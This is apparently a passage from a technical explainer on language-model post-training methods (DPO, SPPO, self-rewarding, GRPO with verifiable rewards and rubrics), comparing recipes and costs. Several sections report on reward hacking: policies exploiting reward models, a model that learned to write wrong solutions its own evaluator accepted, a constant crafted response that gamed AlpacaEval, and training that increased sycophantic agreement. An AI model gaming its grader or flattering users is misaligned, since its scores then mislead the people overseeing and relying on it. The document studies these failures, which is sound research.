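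*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares preference models with people on pairs of responses designed to isolate five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. The models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations. On average, the features had a correlation of +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models tended to favor features that people slightly disliked.

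DPO can over-optimize too, even though it has no separate judge during training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) says the causes differ, because PPO finds unfamiliar responses that the reward model overrates, while DPO overfits its training pairs. Performance follows a similar curve in both cases. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the formula above to DPO-type methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores, and gets half the error of a quadratic curve. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also reports that performance commonly rises and then falls with these methods.

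Both causes can affect SPPO. PairRM can overrate the new responses, and within a round the policy can overfit the pairs selected from them.

### How a moving reference adds up

Replacing the reference policy every round weakens the limit on total drift. Suppose a judge gives every response the same score r in each round. Each round of exact RLHF multiplies the response's probability by exp(r/β), so after T rounds the policy is

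π_T(y|x) ∝ π_start(y|x) × exp(T × r(x, y)/β).

Three rounds thus have the same effect as one round with a third of the KL penalty. With scores of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, the running example gives:

| Round | A | B | C | KL from previous round | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 1.29 |

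The penalties act on the entries in the fifth column, which add up to less than 0.6. Judging by these entries, training seems to be settling down, although the policy is now more than twice that total distance from where it started.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested what happens to a language model over four rounds of RLHF. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO and used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. In each round, the gold model compared the latest policy's responses, and they trained a new proxy reward model on those comparisons.

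In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence exceeded about 200. Fresh labels greatly reduced this over-optimization. With the comparisons from all rounds pooled and the policy restarted from the SFT model each time, the fourth-round policy kept a positive gold score even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization remained.

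Continuing from the previous round's policy worked much worse. The drift accumulated, the policy over-optimized again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth, even with better reward models. Starting each round from a policy partway between the previous round's initial and final policies gave steady improvement on average but didn't fix the worst runs.

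SPPO also continues from the previous policy and never retrains its judge, so it lacks both protections that worked best here. But its rounds were short. Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 PPO steps per round with a very weak KL penalty, and a method that changes the policy less may never go far enough for the gold score to collapse.

Tang and colleagues added a penalty to SPPO for moving away from the original model. This version scored higher on AlpacaEval than the best of their nine rounds of plain SPPO, so the penalty seems to do more than stopping training early would. With Llama-3, penalized SPPO using the small PairRM preference model did about as well as plain SPPO using a preference model 20 times larger. Using the larger model with the penalty added only 0.44 points.

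### Longer and longer answers

Length is the easiest habit to observe. Responses grew longer under SPPO and in Tsai and colleagues' experiments, and the self-rewarding model's responses grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters in two rounds.

Self-play can keep making answers longer because the opponent changes during training. Suppose a judge prefers the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. Against a fixed opponent, a policy gains nothing more from length once its answers are always longer than the opponent's. In self-play, the opponent's answers get longer too, so the policy can gain again by writing even longer ones. PPO has the same problem when the reward model's score keeps rising with length.

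Keeping the policy close to its starting point doesn't necessarily shorten its answers. Tang and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on KL(π‖π_ref) made answers longer, while a penalty on KL(π_ref‖π) made them shorter, so their best Mistral run combined the two. For DPO-type methods, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a length correction in the training objective didn't eliminate over-optimization and may have made it worse. A policy can also exploit features other than length.

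### Judges that favor related models

The final evaluation usually depends on a language model too, and this judge may favor models trained on data generated by itself or a related model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) demonstrates this bias and finds it stronger for small models and subjective questions. According to Tsai and colleagues, the average leakage score, which measures how much a judge favors its own student, is about 24% when the same model generates the data and judges the results. The score is 3% to 9% when two different models from the same family do so.

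Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o as both rater and judge, which exposed their own experiments to this bias. When Llama 3.1 70B replaced GPT-4o as the rater, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o fell from 45.3% to 40.1%, keeping 62% of the original gain. The 5.2-point drop could be because GPT-4o gives better ratings or because it favors answers like its own, and the experiment can't separate the two.

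SPPO avoids the most direct form of leakage because PairRM, not GPT-4 Turbo, chose its training pairs. SPIN's demonstrations came from OpenAI models and GPT-4 grades MT-Bench, so some of SPIN's improvement on that benchmark could come from leakage. The leaderboard tests have fixed answers, so they don't have this problem.

A judge can also give high scores to responses that ignore the instruction. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which a program gave the same specially crafted response to every AlpacaEval instruction. It scored 86.5% after length control, far above any model in this comparison.

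### When the model judges itself

Ordinary RLHF keeps the reward model fixed while the policy trains. Yuan and colleagues wanted to avoid this, and argued that if one model both generates responses and judges them, its judgments could improve along with its responses.

They began with Llama 2 70B and human data from Open Assistant. SFT on 3,200 demonstrations taught the model to answer, and another 1,630 examples taught it to grade. An earlier SFT model had written the grading examples, and the group kept only those whose scores agreed with human rankings. Each later round had four steps:

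1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts.
2. The current model wrote four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model graded each response from 0 to 5, awarding points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The group averaged three gradings per response.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a preference pair, and the model trained on these pairs with DPO.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, plain win rate | Agreement with human rankings | Average length |
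|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one self-rewarding round | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two self-rewarding rounds | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The win rate doubled, and the researchers also preferred the later models in blind comparisons on 50 instructions. However, these win rates aren't corrected for answer length, which more than doubled.

The model became a slightly better judge over two rounds of self-rewarding, with its agreement with human rankings rising 3.0 points, from 78.7% to 81.7%. The human grading examples had added far more before self-rewarding began, since an SFT model trained without them agreed only 65.1% of the time, 13.6 points less. Some of the later 3-point gain could be chance, because the test had only 541 examples. In the final round, the share of top-scored responses that people had also ranked highest fell from 44.3% to 43.2%.

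Scores fell in both self-rewarding rounds on four of the five standard benchmarks that Yuan and colleagues list, though they describe performance as roughly unchanged. GSM8K scores, for example, fell from 60.27 to 59.29 and then 57.70, and scores on a set of difficult science questions fell from 57.51 to 54.51 and then 53.13. They call their results preliminary and leave open whether the model might learn to exploit its own grading.

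Later methods try to strengthen the judge. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, which adds a third task for the model, grading its own gradings. The model also trains on these grades, because a judge that stops improving can be exploited. Meta-Rewarding also counteracts the preference for long answers. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps in mathematics, where the original method brought little improvement.

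### Do the errors compound?

A simplified case shows how they could. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a model whose reward for a response is the response's log-probability under the current policy. Putting this reward into the exact RLHF solution gives

π_next(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x)^(1 + 1/β).

Each round of self-rewarding makes the most likely response, A, more likely. With β = 1, the starting probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 after one round, and 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02 after two. If A is correct, self-rewarding works very well. In the running example, A is the worst answer, so the model becomes more confident in its mistake. A model that grades with a written rubric uses more information than its own probabilities, but it runs a similar risk when its grading and its answers share the same error.

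*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports such a failure. A model answered reasoning problems and evaluated its own solutions. Accuracy improved at first, but after much longer training it dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write wrong solutions that it would accept as correct.

Training can collapse for reasons other than a bad judge. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), a program graded the code written by Qwen-2.5-7B, so the model could not score well with code that only looked correct. With plain REINFORCE, the success rate on competitive programming problems rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps and then fell to nearly zero by step 200. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that optimization dynamics alone can make a self-trained model worse. So if a self-play run gets worse in later rounds, that alone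 is weak evidence that the policy has exploited its judge.

*Survive or Collapse* (2026) studies self-play in which the model proposes the problems it solves and a filter decides which ones can be used for training. Whether the run collapsed depended on how much bad data got through the filter.

A small amount of outside information can be enough to keep training stable. In the experiments in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Yuan and colleagues used human judgements only before the first self-rewarding round. Supplying a few more during training might be a useful safeguard and take little effort, but open-ended questions have no answer key, so people would have to check the responses.

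## How are the methods combined in practice, and what do they cost?

Developers usually run several of these methods one after another. The published recipes differ mainly in whether they include a preference stage such as DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning.

### SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning

Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, releases the data and code for its Olmo models along with the models themselves. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter Think model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, went through three stages after pre-training:

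1. *SFT* on about 2.25 million demonstrations. Two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the responses.
2. *DPO* on 200,000 preference pairs.
3. *Reinforcement learning* with a variant of GRPO on about 105,000 prompts.

In the second stage, Qwen3-32B generated the winning response to each prompt and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B generated the losing one, without anyone comparing the two. This technique, known as *delta learning*, picks the winner by a fixed rule, as SPIN does, but neither response comes from the model being trained.

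Ai2 added this stage because further SFT had stopped helping. A 7-billion-parameter version averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks after SFT. More SFT on Qwen3-32B's responses lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO with the same responses as winners raised it to 72.9. Ai2 suspects these responses were weaker than the demonstrations the model had already seen. But Qwen3-32B averages 83.2 on the same benchmarks, so the model still had plenty to learn from it.

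Ai2 also tested different combinations of the stages on the 7-billion-parameter model. The full sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning did best, averaging 74.1, compared with 72.7 for SFT with DPO, 71.9 for SFT with reinforcement learning, and 70.1 for SFT alone. Each figure comes from a single evaluation, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The two responses in a preference pair need to differ clearly in quality. For its Instruct models, which answer without written reasoning, Ai2 first had a GPT model judge responses from a pool of strong models. Training on these pairs worked no better than training on an older dataset, probably because both responses were usually good. Adding weak models to the pool and always using the worst response as the loser raised the average score from 55.4 to 57.4. Combining these pairs with delta-learning pairs raised it to 60.4.

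This seems to conflict with Tsai and colleagues' finding that requiring a larger score gap made little difference. But their pairs already had the contrast that Ai2's first attempt lacked. Even at the smallest required gap, winners averaged 5.8 points out of 6 and losers averaged 3.7.

Delta learning can also increase sycophantic agreement, a tendency to side with the user. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. Training only on delta-learning pairs led to more sycophantic agreement than training only on the judged pairs. If the larger model's response is always the preferred one, DPO reinforces that model's flaws as well as its skill.

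In Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a newsletter post about the release, one of the developers describes DPO as cheap, stable and easy to iterate on, which helps explain why Ai2 used it here instead of an online method. Ai2 needed to iterate because more preference pairs didn't always help. Scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles stopped improving after 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on competition mathematics kept rising for longer. Ai2 therefore tried several dataset sizes and learning rates for each model.

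### SFT, then reinforcement learning

Mellum 2, a coding model from the software company JetBrains, is trained without a preference stage. In the *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) describe SFT followed by reinforcement learning on about 260,000 prompts. For the version that answers directly, 23% of the prompts are mathematics, 22% code, 19% instruction following and 14% tool use, and the rest are general reasoning and knowledge questions.

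The group's reason is that a program can check the answer to every prompt, so they need no reward model, whose errors could outweigh the useful signal. But their software includes a language model that grades free-form answers, so some rewards may still depend on a model's judgement. The argument also doesn't apply to DPO, which uses no reward model. In Ai2's tests, a DPO stage helped even though reinforcement learning with automatic checks came after it.

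### What larger laboratories do

Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, who both worked on Olmo 3, compare the recipes of larger laboratories in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta ran six rounds of post-training without online reinforcement learning. In each round, Meta used a reward model to pick the best of several responses to every prompt, trained the model on those responses with SFT, and then applied DPO.

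DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, made large-scale reinforcement learning the main training stage. Timbers says that DPO then began to disappear from the leading recipes, and that developers moved preferences into the reward used for reinforcement learning.

In 2026 several laboratories split that stage up. For DeepSeek V4, released in April, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, each with SFT and then reinforcement learning in its own field, and merged them into one general model. Lambert gives three reasons for the change in his notes. First, reinforcement learning had become expensive, and training on mathematics, code and agent tasks in a single run eventually improves one ability while worsening another. Second, specialists are cheap to make, and separate teams can train them in parallel. Third, the technique for merging them had matured.

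*Multi-teacher on-policy distillation* merges the specialists into one general model, the student. The student generates its own responses, and training reduces KL(π‖π_teacher) on each one, where π is the student and π_teacher is the specialist for that kind of prompt. SFT on the teacher's responses would instead reduce KL(π_teacher‖π).

Maximizing the RLHF objective is the same as minimizing KL(π‖π*), where π* is the exact solution. If a specialist had reached π*, a student that copied it in this way would therefore be maximizing the specialist's own objective. In the running example, the student starts with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 for A, B and C, while the teacher's are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's is −1.03 for A and +0.97 for C, so training makes A less likely and C more likely. In a real response, every token gets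 such a number, whereas a reward model gives one score at the end.

Some laboratories work differently. Kimi K2.5, for example, went through SFT and then a single stage of reinforcement learning that covered text and images together. None of the eleven main recipes in the written summary includes a SPIN or SPPO stage, but the sample is small and consists mostly of openly released models, so other production models may use either method.

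### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program takes the place of the reward model. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, the program scores each one, and GRPO or a similar algorithm updates the policy. Ai2 used a different check for each kind of task:

- *Mathematics.* The program puts the final answer into a standard form and compares it with a reference answer. A match scores 1 and anything else 0.
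- *Code.* The program runs the code on test cases. The score is either the share of tests passed or 1 only if all of them pass.
- *Instructions.* Small functions check each constraint in the prompt, and the response scores 1 only if it meets all of them.

Mathematics and code suit this approach because an answer can be hard to find but easy to check. The program that checks answers has no training data for the policy to drift away from, which removes one of the main reasons for a KL penalty. Ai2 and JetBrains both left the penalty out, and Ai2 reports that this caused neither over-optimization nor instability.

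Faulty reasoning can lead to a correct final answer, and incorrect code can pass weak tests. Training on one kind of check may also harm other abilities. When Ai2 trained only on instruction constraints, scores rose on that task but fell on AlpacaEval. Mixing in the other tasks prevented this.

All-or-nothing scores often provide no training signal, because GRPO learns only from differences within a group of responses. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all G responses get the same score is

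p^G + (1 − p)^G.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with p = 0.1 and eight responses per group, in which the model learns nothing from 43% of groups. At p = 0.5, that share falls below 1%. Developers therefore look for problems of medium difficulty. For its 7-billion-parameter Think model, Ai2 sampled eight answers to each prompt before training and dropped the prompts that the model solved more than five times. Kojic and colleagues generate about 1.5 times as many groups as they need and discard those in which every response gets the same score.

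### What is left for preferences

No program can check whether an explanation is clear or a letter has the right tone. About a fifth of the prompts in the last training stage of Olmo 3 Think were general chat, and for these a language model, Qwen3-32B, scored each response between 0 and 1. Ai2's stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) therefore includes some training on scores that can't be verified.

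The scores of Olmo 3 Instruct 7B after each stage show how the work divides:

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 6.7 | 23.5 | 44.3 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |

DPO nearly doubled the AlpacaEval score, and reinforcement learning lowered it slightly. The drop was larger in the 32-billion-parameter version, from 69.7 to 59.8, although 29% of the prompts in the Instruct mix were chat prompts. DPO also produced large gains in mathematics, so a preference stage can improve more than style.

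*Rubrics* are a way to bring open-ended tasks into reinforcement learning. A rubric breaks quality into specific criteria, and a language model checks each of them. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, used this to train models to write research plans. Each question comes with ten yes-or-no criteria of its own, and some general criteria apply to every plan. The reward is

0.7 × share of specific criteria met + 0.3 × share of general criteria met.

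A plan that meets seven of the ten specific criteria and 80% of the general ones scores 0.73. A frozen copy of the starting model grades each plan using a reference answer. The 1.7-billion-parameter model graded too poorly, so a 4-billion-parameter model graded the smaller model's plans.

A rubric can also be too easy to satisfy. In earlier datasets, between 12% and 34% of the criteria could be inferred from the question alone, so a model could get part of its reward by rephrasing the question. Wang and colleagues cut this share to 3.7% by taking the question from a paper's goal and background, and the reference answer from its methods and experiments.

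Training had two stages. The model first learned to imitate a copy of itself that could see the rubric, and was then trained with GRPO using the rubric as the reward. The two stages together raised the average score on five benchmarks by about 5 points for all three model sizes. For the smallest model, SFT on the reference answers added only 0.9 points. However, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the training criteria and also scored the tests, so part of the gain may reflect that model's preferences.

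Rubrics can turn a small amount of human judgement into a reward for training. Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard trained a model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria. To form the reward, they combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of search quality. With this reward, 44% of response groups contained different scores, compared with 6.5% for an all-or-nothing reward. Search results improved by up to 6.7%.

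### What the methods cost

The table counts the networks needed for a training update, the responses sampled, the judgements made on them and the human input.

| Method | Networks | Responses per prompt | Judge calls per prompt | Human input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 0 | 0 | Demonstrations |
| RLHF with PPO | 4 | 1 or more | 1 score per response | Comparisons for the reward model |
| Offline DPO | 2, or 1 with stored reference probabilities | 0 | 0 | Comparisons |
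| SPIN | As for DPO | 1 per round | 0 | Demonstrations |
| SPPO | As for DPO, with the judge run separately | 5 | 10 comparisons | Comparisons for the preference model |
| DNO, as run by Tsai and colleagues | 1, with removable adapters | 5, plus 1 from the teacher | 1 call that rates all six | None |
| GRPO with an automatic check | 1, or 2 with a KL penalty | Often 8 | 0 | Reference answers or tests |
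| GRPO with a rubric | 1 or 2, plus the grader | 8 | 1 or more per response | From none to about 100 expert gradings |

A language model can replace people in nearly every entry in the last column. For Olmo 3, other language models wrote most of the demonstrations and all the preference pairs.

Tsai and colleagues ran three rounds of DNO, an iterative method, using about 64,000 prompts and some 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, about half to write the teacher's responses and half to rate responses. They rated all six responses to a prompt in one call, since rating them separately would have taken about 384,000 calls. Each round took three to four hours to generate responses on four A100 processors, about two hours to rate them and six to eight hours to train. The three rounds took 33 to 42 hours in total, or at most about 170 GPU-hours.

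The group saved memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the network and trains small matrices added to it. Switching these matrices off restores the reference policy, so the group didn't need a second copy of the network.

Reinforcement learning on long reasoning costs far more. Ai2's figures for the 32-billion-parameter Think model imply about 9,200 H100-hours for one SFT run (about $18,000 at Ai2's price of $2 per hour) and at most 1,150 for one DPO run ($2,300). The first reinforcement learning run took about 27,000 hours ($54,000), including at least a day lost to technical problems. Ai2 later continued this run for another 21 days, using about 113,000 more hours ($226,000). The extension raised the score on IFBench, a test with unfamiliar instructions, from 47.6 to 68.1, and performance was still improving when it ended.

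Most of this money pays for generating responses, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens. In a typical step of about 1,000 seconds, the processors that update the policy worked for only 125 seconds. Ai2 estimates that generation used about 5 times as much computing as training for the 32-billion-parameter model and 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter model. Ai2 put much of its engineering into keeping the processors busy, for example by starting a new response as soon as another finished and by updating the policy while responses were still being generated. These changes more than tripled the number of tokens generated per second.

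The balance can be very different for a small model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, a 2026 study of OLMo 2, reran a recipe for a 1-billion-parameter model on 8 A100 processors for SFT and DPO and 16 for reinforcement learning, of which only 4 generated responses. A university group can run even the full Olmo 3 sequence. *WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) ran all three stages on the 7-billion-parameter base model with 32 A100 processors, using 2.15 million demonstrations, 260,000 preference pairs and 170,000 prompts.

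Reinforcement learning already took much more computing than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in 2022. *Large Language Models* (2026) cites 4.9 petaflop/s-days for InstructGPT's SFT and 60 for its PPO training, about 12 times as much. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second. These figures exclude other resources, such as the contractors' time.

### Which method fits which situation?

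When only demonstrations are available, SFT is the place to start, and more or better demonstrations are the first thing to try when it stops helping. If no more or better ones are available, a round of SPIN may help, provided that the existing demonstrations are clearly better than the model's own answers. Delta learning is another option that needs no judge. A weaker model writes the losing responses, and the demonstrations can serve as the winners. Ai2's results make this promising, but Ai2 used newly generated winners, and none of these studies compared the two approaches directly.

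For a fixed set of preference pairs, offline DPO takes the least computation. If another model wrote the responses, SFT on the preferred ones should come first. It helps to train on several amounts of data and read samples from each resulting model, because accuracy on held-out pairs can keep rising while the model's writing gets worse. When there are few pairs and enough computing power, training a separate preference model on them may make better use of them.

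Generating fresh responses is worthwhile when a team has a reliable judge, whether a reward model, a preference model or a rubric. Iterative DPO is the simplest choice, and a team that already has the software for it can switch to SPPO by changing the loss and recording win rates. GRPO suits teams that can generate text continuously. With any of these methods, the team should use a second judge, not used in training, to decide when to stop. If the available judge is weak, offline DPO on human comparisons is safer.

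SFT followed by GRPO is the standard choice for mathematics, code and other tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. The model must already solve some of the problems, or every group of responses will score zero. A short DPO stage beforehand takes little compute by comparison and improved the final result in Ai2's tests. If the model also has to hold a conversation, the training mix should include open-ended prompts scored by a judge.
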